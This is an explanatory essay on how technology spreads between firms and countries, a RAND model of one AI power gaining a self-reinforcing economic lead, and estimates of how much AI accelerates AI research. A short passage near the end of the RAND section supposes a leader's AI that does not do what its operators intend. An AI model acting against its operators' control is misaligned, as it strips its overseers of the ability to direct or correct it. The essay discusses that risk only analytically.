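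Another explanation is that the American workforce has grown more slowly since the 1980s, which leaves less room for new firms. The economists Ernest Liu, Atif Mian and Amir Sufi blame falling interest rates. In their model, low rates make distant profits more valuable to both leaders and followers, but leaders respond more strongly because followers are further from earning any. Information technology may also have favoured large firms, which can spread the cost of software over more sales.

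Delli Gatti, Terranova and Turco (2023), in *Mind the Knowledge Gap!*, reproduced most of the same trends in a simulation of inventing and imitating firms. This makes the imitation explanation more plausible, since it doesn't depend on the details of one model. But a model can show only that slower imitation would be enough to cause the trends. The estimate of at least half also depends on which other causes Akcigit and Ates included and how they modelled them.

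### How soon rivals learn, and how soon they enter

Imitation seems to have become much faster during the twentieth century. *First-Mover Advantage and the Speed of Competitive Entry, 1887-1986* (Agarwal and Gort, 2001) measured the time between the launch of 46 major new products in the United States and the arrival of their first competitors. The average fell from almost 33 years at the turn of the century to 3.4 years for products launched between 1967 and 1986. Each average covers only some of the 46 products, so the exact figures are uncertain, but a nearly tenfold fall is unlikely to be due to chance.

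This is consistent with Akcigit and Ates, because the decline they describe had just begun in 1986, when the data end. A competitor can also enter a market quickly yet remain far behind the leader in cost or quality.

Information about an innovation leaks even before competitors enter the market. In a 1985 study of 100 American firms, the economist Edwin Mansfield found that rivals generally knew about a firm's decision to develop a new product or process within 12 to 18 months. Once the product or process existed, details of how it worked generally leaked out within about a year.

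Competitors took 3.4 years to enter, so these figures suggest that ignorance accounts for less than half of a typical delay. The comparison is rough because the samples differ, but designing a rival product, building a factory and finding customers probably take most of the time. In a patent race, a delay of a year or more before the leader notices could be enough to keep a close follower trying.

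### Shorter lags between countries, but wider income gaps

Technologies take much longer to spread between countries than between firms. *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Hobijn, 2010) estimates that countries adopted a technology 45 years after its invention on average, based on data for 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries. Newer technologies spread faster, and estimates that include more recent inventions put the average at 41 years.

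The lag between countries can be much shorter for newer technologies. Indonesia adopted steam and motor ships 131 years after Britain, while Vietnam adopted computers only 11 years after the United States.

The income gap between rich and poor countries grew enormously over the past two centuries, which is surprising if poor countries now get new technologies much sooner. Diego Comin and Martí Mestieri tried to explain the growing gap in *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere* (2022), using data on 25 technologies in 139 countries. A graph of a technology's use over time has a similar shape in most countries, but in some it starts later or stays lower throughout. Comin and Mestieri used the later start to measure the *adoption lag* and the lower level to measure how intensively a country used the technology once it had arrived.

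Countries became more alike in how long they took to adopt new technologies, but their intensity of use diverged. A country may get its first tractors soon after everyone else and still have very few of them decades later. Possible reasons include barriers to adoption and policies that hold back particular industries.

The income gap between two countries can widen even as the follower adopts new technologies sooner, if it uses them less intensively than the leader does. Suppose that the best technology improves by 2 percent a year. If the follower is 50 years behind but uses each technology as intensively as the leader, the leader is 2.7 times as productive. If the lag shrinks to 10 years, the ratio falls to 1.2. But if the follower also uses the newer technologies only a third as intensively, and its output falls in proportion, the ratio rises to 3.7.

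Comin and Mestieri found that adoption lags explained much of the growing income gap between countries in the nineteenth century. Technical progress was speeding up in the leading countries, while countries with long lags were still adopting technologies from an earlier period of slower progress. In the twentieth century, the income gap grew because countries differed more and more in how intensively they used the technologies they had adopted.

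The time lag, unlike the adoption lag, combines the effects of a technology arriving late and not spreading very far. Uruguay's electricity use in 1990 matched that of the United States in 1949, a time lag of 41 years. Spain in 2002 had about as many personal computers per person as the United States in 1989, a lag of 13 years. We can't tell from either number which cause was responsible.

### When the gap is too wide to copy across

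One might expect followers to grow faster the further behind they are, because they have more to copy. Nelson and Phelps (1965), in *Investment in Humans, Technological Diffusion and Economic Growth*, turned this idea into a model. If T is the best available technology and A is the follower's, then

growth rate of A = φ·(T − A)/A

where φ is higher in countries with a better-educated population, because educated people are quicker to understand and adopt new methods.

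If the best technology grows at rate g, the follower's growth rate eventually settles at g too. Setting the right-hand side equal to g gives a long-run ratio T/A of 1 + g/φ. With g at 2 percent and φ at 4 percent, the leader ends up 1.5 times as advanced as the follower, which puts the follower about 20 years behind. With φ at 1 percent, the ratio is 3 and the lag is about 55 years.

In this model, a poorly educated country stays further behind, but no country keeps falling further behind forever. If the gap gets wider than 1 + g/φ, the follower grows faster than the leader until the gap returns to that level.

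In 1991 the economist Bart Verspagen proposed a model in which catching up can fail. In the model, a wider gap gives a country more to copy but makes each part harder to absorb, because a country that is very far behind may lack the engineers, equipment and suppliers to use what it copies. Economists call the ability to understand and apply other people's knowledge *absorptive capacity*.

A simple example has the same form. Let G be the natural logarithm of the ratio between the leader's level and the follower's, and suppose that

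dG/dt = 0.2 − G·e^(−G)

The 0.2 is how much the leader's own research would widen the gap each period if the follower copied nothing. The second term represents imitation, where G is how much there is to copy and e^(−G) is the share of it the follower can absorb.

Imitation is zero when the leader and follower are level. It increases with the gap, G, until G reaches 1, where the leader is 2.7 times as advanced as the follower, and then declines. It exactly offsets the leader's edge when G is 0.26 and again when G is 2.54.

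If the gap G is below 0.26, imitation is too weak to offset the leader's edge, so the gap widens. Between 0.26 and 2.54, imitation is stronger than the edge, and the gap shrinks to 0.26, where the leader is 1.3 times as advanced as the follower. Above 2.54, imitation is again too weak, and the gap grows without limit.

Whether a follower catches up can therefore depend on how far behind it starts. If the leader is 12 times as advanced, the follower narrows the ratio to 1.3, but if the leader is 14 times as advanced, the follower never recovers, even though it learns by the same rule. The threshold is a ratio of about 13.

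The threshold falls quickly as the leader's edge grows:

| Leader's edge | Ratio at which smaller gaps settle | Ratio above which the gap grows without limit |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 36 |
| 0.2 | 1.3 | 13 |
| 0.3 | 1.6 | 5.9 |
| 0.4 | none | every gap grows |

Imitation can offset a leader's edge of at most 1/e, or about 0.37. If the edge is larger, the gap grows even if the leader and follower start level.

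A temporary increase in the leader's edge can therefore create a permanent lead. Suppose the gap has settled at 0.26 and the edge then rises from 0.2 to 0.6. After about eight periods, the gap passes 2.54 and will keep growing even if the edge returns to 0.2. If the edge returns to 0.2 after four periods, the follower recovers completely. An increase to 0.4 would also create a permanent lead, but it would have to last about 33 periods, because imitation almost offsets the edge when the gap is near 1.

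Greater absorptive capacity greatly raises the threshold. If the last factor is e^(−G/2) instead of e^(−G), so that a widening gap makes learning harder only half as quickly, the threshold rises from a ratio of 13 to nearly 1,300. The most that imitation can offset doubles to 0.74, but the ratio at which smaller gaps settle hardly changes, falling from 1.30 to 1.25. Better schools or more engineers may thus do little for a follower that is already close, but determine whether a distant one catches up.

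The numbers in this example are invented, and real thresholds are hard to measure. Countries that fail to catch up often have wars, bad governments or little access to foreign markets as well as a wide technology gap, so their failure doesn't prove that the gap was too wide. Between 1970 and 2000, countries became more alike in education and basic infrastructure, but rich and poor countries moved further apart in how much they innovated.

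In later (2001) work on the rich countries of the OECD, Verspagen found that most were still converging on the group's average while the United States was pulling away. A country's own research seemed to have become crucial for catching up, not just for advancing the best technology.

If that is right, the step-by-step models may be too optimistic about imitation. They add the imitation rate to the follower's own research, so a follower can cut its research and go on copying as fast as before. In the earlier example, raising h to 0.5 led the follower to cut its research by almost three quarters. A real follower that did this might lose the experts who understand what the leader is doing, and its imitation rate would then fall.

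## Two AI powers: RAND's model of a lead that feeds itself

Imitation helps a follower catch up with the leader, while learning from use and reinvesting income can widen the gap. *Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026), a report for the American research organisation RAND, combines these forces in a model of two countries, or blocs of countries, competing in artificial general intelligence (AGI). Here, AGI means AI that can do any work people can do.

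A *decisive economic advantage* is a state in which economic feedback keeps widening the leader's advantage, so that no policy open to the follower can restore the balance in time to matter. The definition doesn't depend on the size of the lead, so a 5 percent lead that feeds itself may qualify, while a tenfold lead that is fading doesn't. The term adapts the philosopher Nick Bostrom's "decisive strategic advantage", which means enough superiority to dominate the world. Davidson (2025), in *Could One Country Outgrow the Rest of the World*, explored whether a country could reach that position without aggression, by outgrowing everyone else. Sytsma makes a narrower claim, about income, and takes no position on whether income would turn into military or political power.

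### Four gaps and three equations

The model tracks four gaps between the leader and the follower:

- Δx, the technology gap: how productive each unit of labour is, whether human or AI
- Δz, the deployment gap: how much AI labour adds to the human workforce
- Δh, the hardware gap: the chips, data centres and power available to run AI
- Δy, the income gap: output per person

Each gap is the natural logarithm of the ratio between the two sides. A value of 0 means the two sides are level, 0.69 means the leader has twice as much, and 4.6 means it has a hundred times as much. Doubling a gap squares the ratio, so a tenfold lead becomes a hundredfold one.

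Three equations describe how the gaps change:

dΔx/dt = φ + λx·Δx + β·min(Δz, Δh)

dΔz/dt = ξ + ρ·Δx + λz·Δz − τ·max(Δz − Δh, 0)

dΔh/dt = ψ + μ·Δy + λh·Δh

In the first equation, the leader's technology pulls ahead because the leader learns from the AI it has deployed, but only from AI it has the hardware to run. In the second, better technology encourages more deployment, but deployment slows when it exceeds what the hardware can support. In the third, a richer country buys more hardware.

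| Parameter | Meaning | Range in the simulations | Basis for the range |
|---|---|---|---|
| λx | Rate at which a technology gap grows (if positive) or fades (if negative) by itself | −0.30 to 0.50 | Research becoming obsolete; conjecture about AI that improves AI |
| λz | The same for deployment | −0.36 to −0.09 | Spread of smartphones |
| λh | The same for hardware | −0.37 to −0.10 | Time needed to build chip factories and data centres |
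| β | Learning from deployment | 0 to 1 | None |
| ρ | Effect of better technology on deployment | 0 to 1 | None |
| τ | Strength of the brake when hardware is scarce | 0.1 to 0.9 | None |
| μ | Effect of income on hardware | 0.003 to 0.1 | AI investment of 0.3 to 10 percent of national income |
| φ, ξ, ψ | Temporary head starts in technology, deployment and hardware | 0 to 1 | None |

If investment responds quickly to higher productivity and hardware is plentiful, the income gap is Δx + Δz. If investment is slow, the gap starts at 70 percent of that, because machines and buildings, which account for the other 30 percent of income, take time to build up. With depreciation at 10 percent a year, the shortfall then shrinks by about 7 percent a year.

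### When a lead fades

Once the temporary head starts are over, φ, ξ and ψ are zero and the gaps drive each other. Suppose that hardware is plentiful, so only Δx and Δz matter, and that both grow at the same rate g. The first two equations become

(g − λx)·Δx = β·Δz

(g − λz)·Δz = ρ·Δx

Multiplying them together and cancelling Δx·Δz gives (g − λx)(g − λz) = β·ρ. This quadratic has two solutions, and the larger one decides what happens in the long run:

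g = ½·[λx + λz + √((λx − λz)² + 4·β·ρ)]

The lead fades only if g is negative. That requires λx + λz to be negative and larger in size than the square root. Squaring both and subtracting (λx − λz)² leaves 4·λx·λz > 4·β·ρ, so there are two conditions:

λx + λz < 0 and λx·λz > β·ρ

The second condition is easy to interpret when λx and λz are both negative. A deployment gap of 1, held constant, supports a technology gap of β/|λx|, and a technology gap of 1, held constant, supports a deployment gap of ρ/|λz|. If the product of these two ratios is above 1, a deployment gap supports a technology gap large enough to support an even larger deployment gap. The lead then grows, even though either gap would fade without the other. Sytsma calls this a "development flywheel".

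Neither condition depends on the size of the lead, so this model has no threshold, unlike Verspagen's model of catch-up between countries. As long as hardware doesn't change from plentiful to scarce, a given set of parameters makes either every lead grow or every lead fade.

### When hardware is scarce

If the leader wants to deploy more AI than its hardware can run, Δh takes the place of Δz in both learning and income. With fast investment, the system becomes

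dΔx/dt = λx·Δx + β·Δh

dΔh/dt = μ·Δx + (λh + μ)·Δh

The same steps as before give the conditions for a lead to fade:

λx + λh + μ < 0 and λx·(λh + μ) > β·μ

When they fail, the leader's extra income pays for hardware, the hardware lets it run more AI, and what it learns from doing so raises its income again. A shortage of chips therefore limits how fast the leader can expand but can also protect it from a poorer rival. Slow investment delays the result without changing its direction. This is Sytsma's own conclusion for plentiful hardware, and when λx is negative, the algebra leads to the same inequality for scarce hardware.

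### Four scenarios

Sytsma illustrates the model with four sets of parameters. The gaps are logarithms, so each doubling time below is the time it takes for the ratio to be squared.

| Scenario | β·ρ and λx·λz | Gap with plentiful hardware | β·μ and λx·(λh + μ) | Gap with scarce hardware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scaling wall | 0.005 and 0.0625 | halves in 3.9 years | 0.0005 and 0.06 | halves in 3.1 years |
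| Stable gap | 0.08 and 0.0225 | doubles in 5.2 years | 0.01 and 0.015 | halves in 32 years |
| Development flywheel | 0.81 and 0.04 | doubles in 1.0 year | 0.09 and 0.02 | doubles in 4.5 years |
| Intelligence explosion | 0.01 and −0.01 | doubles in 4.9 years | 0.015 and 0.005 | doubles in 3.5 years |

In the "scaling wall" scenario, advances leak quickly to the follower, the leader learns little from deployment, and most of a lead disappears within a decade.

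In the "development flywheel", λx, λz and λh are all −0.2, so each gap would halve in about three and a half years if the others didn't widen it. But β and ρ are both 0.9, so β·ρ is twenty times λx·λz. The growth rate is −0.2 + 0.9 = 0.7 a year, so the logarithmic gap roughly doubles each year while hardware is plentiful. A 10 percent lead would become 21 percent after one year, 46 percent after two and more than double after three.

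That pace wouldn't last. The scenario starts with equal head starts in technology, deployment and hardware, but deployment would then grow much faster than hardware if nothing limited it, so hardware runs short almost at once. The slower loop through income and hardware then sets the growth rate, at 0.15. This is close to the 0.14 of the "intelligence explosion", where technology reinforces itself (λx = 0.1), which is why the two scenarios end up with similar income gaps after twenty years.

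The lead in the "stable gap" case shrinks slowly, and only because hardware is scarce. Like the flywheel, this case fails the test for plentiful hardware, since 0.08 exceeds 0.0225, so with unlimited chips the lead would grow. With scarce hardware, the margin is so small (0.015 against 0.01) that the lead takes about 32 years to halve and looks nearly constant over the twenty years of the simulation. If μ rose from 0.05 to 0.07, as it might if the leader spent more of its income on data centres, the inequality would reverse (0.012 against 0.014) and the lead would grow.

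The scenarios also show what happens if a follower suddenly matches the leader's AI. Many people thought this had happened in January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that seemed to equal the best American ones at much lower cost. In a post also called *Decisive Economic Advantage*, Sytsma replies that equal models would not close the gaps in deployment or infrastructure. If the technology gap drops to zero overnight after the flywheel scenario has settled into its scarce-hardware growth, the leader still has more hardware, so it learns faster and pulls ahead again. The follower's breakthrough sets the leader back about three and a half years but does not end its lead.

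### Four thousand simulations

Since nobody knows the parameters, Sytsma drew them at random, with every value in each range equally likely. The head start lasted 3, 6, 12 or 24 months before fading, and investment was fast or slow. Sytsma ran each of the eight combinations 500 times, and each run simulated twenty years. The largest possible head starts were substantial, because a value of 1 for two years multiplies the leader's advantage about sevenfold before any feedback.

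About 21 percent of the runs converged, meaning their parameters made a lead fade. In 51 percent, the leader's income reached a hundred times the follower's within twenty years. If the two sides began level, the leader's economy would have to grow about 26 percentage points a year faster to open that gap in twenty years. With a hundredfold gap, a leader that spent a tenth of its income on hardware would spend ten times the follower's entire income.

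The other 28 percent of runs were diverging, but far more slowly. In a footnote, Sytsma puts their average income ratio after twenty years at only 1.3. The statement that most runs diverge counts them together with the hundredfold cases, which makes dominance seem more common in the model than it is.

A longer head start made the gaps more extreme but hardly changed how many runs diverged:

| Length of head start | Converged, fast and slow investment | Reached a hundredfold gap, fast and slow investment |
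|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 20% and 24% | 46% and 39% |
| 6 months | 20% and 22% | 53% and 45% |
| 12 months | 21% and 20% | 57% and 46% |
| 24 months | 22% and 20% | 62% and 58% |

This pattern follows from the equations, in which the head start sets the size of the gap when feedback takes over and the other parameters determine whether the gap then grows. If it does grow, doubling the initial gap lets the leader reach any given lead one doubling time sooner. When the two powers converge, the larger lead still fades.

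Of the 2,024 runs that reached a hundredfold gap, 1,942, or 96 percent, had a positive λx. In another 80 the cause was reinvestment in hardware, and in only two it was the development flywheel alone. Pure flywheels are rare because hardware soon limits deployment. The median time to a hundredfold gap was about 10 years with self-reinforcing technology and 14.5 years without it. The fastest runs took only three years.

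### How the ranges shape the result

In the post about the report, Sytsma concludes that "decisive dynamics do not require exceptional assumptions". The range for λx makes that hard to accept. It runs from −0.30 to 0.50, so technology is self-reinforcing in five eighths of the draws. λz is always negative, so whenever λx is positive, λx·λz is negative and can't exceed β·ρ, and the run must diverge if hardware is plentiful. The run also diverges if hardware is scarce, because the two conditions for a lead to fade can't both hold when λx is positive. About 2,500 of the 4,000 runs therefore diverge by construction.

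All 844 converging runs must come from the roughly 1,500 with a negative λx:

| | Runs | Converged | Diverged, but stayed below a hundredfold gap | Reached a hundredfold gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| λx positive | about 2,500 | 0 | about 558 (22%) | 1,942 (78%) |
| λx negative | about 1,500 | 844 (56%) | about 574 (38%) | 82 (5.5%) |
| All | 4,000 | 844 (21%) | 1,132 (28%) | 2,024 (51%) |

More than half of the runs without self-reinforcing technology converge, and about one in eighteen reaches a hundredfold gap. The headline figure of about half is therefore mostly a consequence of giving self-reinforcement a probability of 62.5 percent. Someone who gives it a probability of q can estimate the chance of a hundredfold gap as

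5.5% + 72% × q

if everything else stays the same. At q = 62.5 percent this gives the 51 percent in the simulations, and at q = 10 percent it gives about 13 percent.

The upper limit of 0.50 for λx is also doubtful. Sytsma starts from estimates that automating AI research would make software progress three to six times as fast, then assumes that half of this progress counts towards technology and that the leader keeps a quarter of the speed-up. This adds 0.53 a year to the logarithm of the leader's technology. But that is a fixed addition to the leader's growth, like φ, whereas the model multiplies λx by the current gap. Starting from a 10 percent lead, a fixed addition of 0.5 a year puts the leader 163 times ahead after ten years, while a λx of 0.5 puts it about 1.4 million times ahead, even with no help from deployment. A positive λx makes sense if the speed-up increases as the leader gets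 further ahead, but the estimate of 0.53 doesn't measure that increase.

Sytsma acknowledges that there is also no evidence for letting β, the strength of learning from deployment, go as high as 1. Evidence from factories suggests a much lower value. On a 20 percent learning curve, a firm that always makes 2.7 times as much as its rival (a logarithmic gap of 1) ends up about 1.4 times as productive (a gap of 0.32). In the model, the corresponding technology gap is β/|λx|. If λx is −0.15, a β of only about 0.05 matches the learning curve. With that value and the other parameters in the middle of their ranges, a lead fades whether hardware is plentiful or scarce. AI may learn from use faster than factories do, but the evidence on usage data doesn't establish how much.

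Another of the model's choices, how it links hardware to income, favours the follower. If both countries spent the same share of income on hardware, a country that stayed twice as rich would eventually have twice as much hardware. In the "stable gap" scenario, it ends up with only about 26 percent more, because μ is a third of the size of λh. For hardware to be proportional to income in the long run, μ would have to equal λh in size. Then λh + μ would be zero, and even the weakest learning from deployment would make the lead grow.

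Hardware also accounts for most of the convergence in the simulations. Given the ranges for the other parameters, about 86 percent of the runs with a negative λx would have failed the test for plentiful hardware. A little over half pass the test for scarce hardware, which is close to the share that converged. So even if AI never improves itself, whether a lead lasts in the model depends heavily on how quickly a rich country can turn money into chips and electricity.

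### What the follower can do

Sytsma reran every hundredfold case with the follower acting once the leader was five times as rich. One policy, "full-stack denial", is meant to slow the leader's research and restrict its chips and infrastructure. Its medium version cuts β and μ by 20 percent, strengthens the hardware brake by 40 percent, and lowers λx by 0.04 and λh by 0.02. The other, "ecosystem containment", uses technical standards and purchasing rules to keep the leader's AI out of other markets. Its medium version cuts β by 10 percent and ρ by 20 percent, and lowers λz by 0.02. For both policies, the changes are half as large in the weak version and one and a half times as large in the strong version.

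| Share of hundredfold gaps avoided by year 20 | Weak | Medium | Strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denial, self-reinforcing technology | 3% | 6% | 12% |
| Denial, no self-reinforcement | 30% | 68% | 93% |
| Containment, self-reinforcing technology | 0.3% | 0.6% | 0.8% |
| Containment, no self-reinforcement | 10% | 15% | 19% |

Denial works far better when the lead depends on hardware, because it weakens several links in the loop. In the flywheel scenario with scarce hardware, medium denial lengthens the gap's doubling time from 4.5 years to about 13, and strong denial lengthens it to more than a century. Self-reinforcing technology is harder to stop because strong denial lowers λx by only 0.06, and seven eighths of the positive draws exceeded 0.06. Where denial failed to prevent a hundredfold gap in these cases, even strong denial delayed it by only 1.3 years on average.

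These percentages depend on the assumed size of each policy's effects, which Sytsma didn't estimate from real policies. It is also unclear how a follower would impose denial on a leader. In the best-known real example, American controls on exports of advanced chips to China, the leader imposes denial on the follower.

Sytsma concludes that timing matters more than strength. When technology was self-reinforcing, strong denial avoided about a quarter of the hundredfold gaps if it began early, compared with 12 percent if it began at a fivefold gap. The case is weaker for technology that doesn't reinforce itself, because going from weak to strong denial at the same fivefold gap raised the success rate from 30 to 93 percent, while starting strong denial somewhat earlier made little difference.

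Delay is harmful in the model mainly because the simulation has a finishing line. A policy that makes the lead's growth rate negative will eventually shrink a lead of any size, while one that leaves it positive can only slow the lead's growth. In the flywheel scenario, a leader that is twice as rich as its rival needs about 12 more years to become a hundred times as rich, and one that is five times as rich needs about 7. Medium denial raises these times to roughly 34 and 19 years. Acting early makes it more likely that the simulation's twenty years will end before the leader becomes a hundred times as rich.

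### What would limit the gap

The equations are linear, so a follower closes the same share of the logarithmic gap each year however far behind it is. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), a study of how countries could verify limits on AI, similarly assumes that a follower, which starts six months behind, closes a fixed fraction of the capability gap every month in addition to doing its own research.

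A follower might instead close a larger share of a wider gap, as in Nelson and Phelps's model. Sytsma notes in a footnote that catch-up of this kind would turn endless divergence into a very large but finite gap, and would also make some diverging cases converge. Suppose that a gap G would otherwise grow at 15 percent a year, and that each additional unit of G strengthens catch-up by 5 percentage points:

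dG/dt = 0.15·G − 0.05·G²

The gap stops growing when G reaches 3, at which point the leader is 20 times as rich as the follower. The follower never catches up, but the lead stays well below a hundredfold. If absorptive capacity instead falls as the gap widens, a lead could last even when the linear model predicts that it will fade, which would give a follower a better reason to act early. Sytsma simulates neither possibility, although the strength of catch-up is unlikely to stay constant all the way from parity to a hundredfold gap.

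The model also assumes that AI is a perfect substitute for human labour, so more AI can always make up for fewer workers. If people remain essential for some tasks, extra AI raises output by less. In Sytsma's example, a 10 percent lead in AI labour might raise effective labour by only 5 percent, which weakens every loop that runs through deployment to a similar degree. This effect disappears once AI does nearly all the work, so imperfect substitution may delay a decisive advantage without preventing it.

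We can't work out from a hundredfold income gap how many years behind the follower is. If the leader's income doubled every year, a follower with a constant lag of 6.6 years would be a hundred times poorer. In a simple model from the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, developing countries adopt AI a fixed number of years late, and in the central scenario this leaves their average income at about a fifth of what it would have been without the delay. Sytsma's equations contain only ratios between the two sides, so we can't use them to tell whether the follower's time lag is constant or growing.

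The model leaves out several factors that could help either side. The two blocs don't trade goods or AI services, although a follower might grow richer by buying the leader's AI and then put less effort into building its own. The model also has no allies or other countries. It treats hardware as a single quantity, while a real leader could have plenty of chips but too little electricity. The parameters never change, so no breakthrough can suddenly put the follower ahead.

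In the model, the leader's AI also always does what its operators intend. If a real leader couldn't control a powerful system and had to hold it back, it would lose some of the deployment that the model's results depend on. If it used the system anyway, it might suffer damage that no income gap would make up for.

Nobody seems to have published a detailed critique of the model yet. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), a report by the Washington think tank CNAS, offers a broader counterargument, though not as a reply to Sytsma. It argues that AGI would not automatically make the United States or China dominant, because the country that had it would still need to find valuable tasks it could do more cheaply than the alternatives, which might sometimes prove unworkable. In the model, this would mean a low ρ, with better technology leading to little extra deployment. At ρ = 0, the development flywheel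 stops, and the hardware loop can continue only if the leader already has uses for more AI than it can run.

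## AI that speeds up AI research

In Sytsma's simulations, nearly all the hundredfold gaps arose where a lead in technology was self-reinforcing. The usual reason to expect this is that AI can do AI research, so whoever has the best AI can improve it fastest. But discoveries also get harder as the easy ones run out, so the ratio between leader and follower grows only if better AI speeds up research more than this difficulty slows it down.

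### The research equation

Economists write the balance between the two effects as

dA/dt = A^(1−d)·R^e

A is the level of AI software, which one can measure by how little computing power it needs to reach a given ability. R is research input, the work of human or AI researchers. The number d measures how fast ideas get harder to find. A fixed research effort improves software by the same percentage every year if d is 0, and by the same absolute amount if d is 1, in which case the percentage falls as software improves. The number e is below 1 if researchers duplicate each other's work, so that doubling their number less than doubles progress.

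The *returns to research*, r = e/d, are the number of times software doubles when cumulative research input doubles. If AI does all the research, R rises in proportion to A, and the equation becomes

dA/dt = A^(1−d+e) = A^(1+d(r−1))

This is the growth law with a feedback exponent of p = 1 + d(r − 1), so growth accelerates only if r exceeds 1.

Suppose d is 1, so p equals r, and two developers each rely on their own AI. The leader's software starts 1.5 times as advanced as the follower's.

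| Follower's improvement since the start | Ratio gap if r = 0.8 | Ratio gap if r = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 10-fold | 1.30 | 1.9 |
| 100-fold | 1.18 | 3.0 |
| 1,000-fold | 1.11 | 6.4 |

The time lag stays constant in both columns. With r at 1.2, the leader's level would become infinite by the time the follower had improved about 350,000-fold, so something would have to stop the growth before then.

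People still do part of the research, which weakens the feedback. If doubling A raises R by only f doublings, then p is 1 + d(f·r − 1), and growth accelerates only if f·r exceeds 1. With f at 1/2, r would have to be above 2. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, reach the same threshold by adding up the strengths of all the loops through which better software leads to further improvements. (Sytsma's λx is positive under the same condition.)

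### How large is r?

If software and research input both grow at steady rates, r is the growth rate of software divided by that of research input. Cunningham and colleagues report that the computing power needed to train a model as good as GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, fell 700-fold by 2026, which means software efficiency doubled about every nine months. If research input doubled every twelve months over that period, r was 1.3, and if it doubled every six months, r was 0.7. Outsiders can't tell which is closer. Cunningham and colleagues list the pace of software progress inside the companies and how the companies split their research spending among the biggest unknowns.

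Researchers at Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI, looked for kinds of software with better records. In *Estimating Idea Production*, Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024) compared several statistical methods. They estimated r at about 0.8 for the chess program Stockfish, whose developers test every proposed change in public. Their estimate for computer vision was about 1.4, but with a wide margin of error. Chess programs and image classifiers may also be poor guides to language models.

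Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, started from such estimates and asked how they should change for AI that does its own research. Training efficiency leaves out some improvements, such as better ways of using a trained model, which suggests a higher r. But companies' computing power for experiments also grew over the period, so researchers were not responsible for all of the progress, which suggests a lower r. Eth and Davidson concluded that the feedback could well outweigh the diminishing returns. In a follow-up the same year, Davidson and Houlden used a central value of 1.2 for r and a range from 0.4 to 3.6.

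Within that range, a lead could either fade quickly or grow explosively. The central value is a judgement based on adjustments rather than a measurement. The value of r could also change over time, and it would eventually have to fall if there is a limit to how efficient software can get.

### Does research run out of computing power?

AI researchers test ideas by training models, which takes chips. If AI multiplies the number of researchers but the number of chips stays the same, the extra researchers may have to wait to run experiments. How much this matters depends on the *elasticity of substitution*, which measures how easily one input can replace another. The table shows how research input changes in the standard formula if labour and computing power start out equally important.

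| Elasticity of substitution | Research input with 100 times the labour | With unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|
| 2.58 | 35 times | no limit |
| 0.8 | 5.3 times | 16 times |
| 0.5 | 1.98 times | 2 times |
| 0 | no change | no change |

Below 1, computing power sets a ceiling. Feedback may be strong at first, but f falls towards zero as the ceiling gets closer, and the acceleration ends whatever the value of r.

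In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to estimate the elasticity using data from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek for 2014 to 2024. Computing power became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay, so they used the extent to which companies shifted towards it to measure how well it replaces people, and got an elasticity of 2.58. When they instead assumed that research depends on the number of experiments close in size to the largest models, the estimate fell to about zero, because each of those experiments has become more expensive. The same data thus support both the top and the bottom row of the table.

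Davidson had already offered a reason to doubt the bottom row. The largest models have grown faster than companies' total computing power, so companies can run fewer experiments at that size than they once could. If such experiments were essential, software progress should have slowed, but it did not. This is evidence against an elasticity of zero, but it is consistent with a value of 0.8. Researchers may also have compensated by learning from small experiments, using methods that can't be extended much further. Ho and Whitfill have since argued that only new experiments can settle the question. A company could, for example, give similar research teams different amounts of computing power and compare their progress.

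### Getting more from each experiment

Better researchers may also need fewer experiments. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured this with eight research tasks, such as choosing training data for a small language model. The AI under test designed the experiments and interpreted the results, while a second AI, kept the same across runs, wrote the code. Each attempt had 40 hours on a single chip. At least two experts attempted each task under the same conditions, and the best human attempt served as the standard.

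The top model, Claude Opus 5.5, reached the same score as the experts with less than half the computing power, making it 2.3 times as efficient (confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). The efficiency of the leading models doubled every 14 months until December 2025 and every three months after that.

If this carries over to the largest experiments, a shortage of chips is less of an obstacle than it looks, since a researcher who is twice as efficient gets the same benefit as from a chip that is twice as fast. But there are several reasons for caution. The tasks fit on one chip and came with quick, reliable scores. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four of the tasks, the efficiency of two models fell by roughly half, although with so few tasks the drop could be chance. Final scores, as opposed to the speed of reaching them, have doubled only every 14.6 months, with no sign of acceleration.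 And in 540 submissions the models combined, tuned and sometimes modified known methods but never invented one. (Nor did the human experts, most of whose entries were also combinations.)

These results are evidence about f, the strength of the link from better AI to more research. They are not evidence about d, because the tasks stay the same as the models improve, whereas in real research the easy problems run out. The test also did not include choosing which problem to work on, which is often the hardest part of research.

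### How much faster is research now?

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that in October 2026 the company's agents (AIs that carry out tasks over many steps) completed 46 percent of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. Success varied widely by type of task. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents succeeded at 79 percent of checks on training runs but failed at 75 percent of tasks that involved writing code to run models. Some researchers' agents cost $23,000 a day.

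These figures count finished tasks, and the effect on progress could be much smaller if the remaining tasks slow the research down. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* made a similar point about the company's previous report. Researchers were running more experiments than ever as they used agents more, but they also had much more computing power. Estimating r requires knowing how much total research input grew and how much software improved in return.

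The evaluation organisation METR came closer to measuring progress itself. It studied Anthropic, the developer of Claude, from the inside and estimated in November that the company was making AI progress about twice as fast as in the past, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 percent of the acceleration. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) convert this into a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI, which is 80 percent of a doubling on a logarithmic scale. They stress that this is a much larger effect than making employees 1.7 times as productive. If e were 1/2, for instance, a 1.7-fold speed-up would require 2.9 times the research input.

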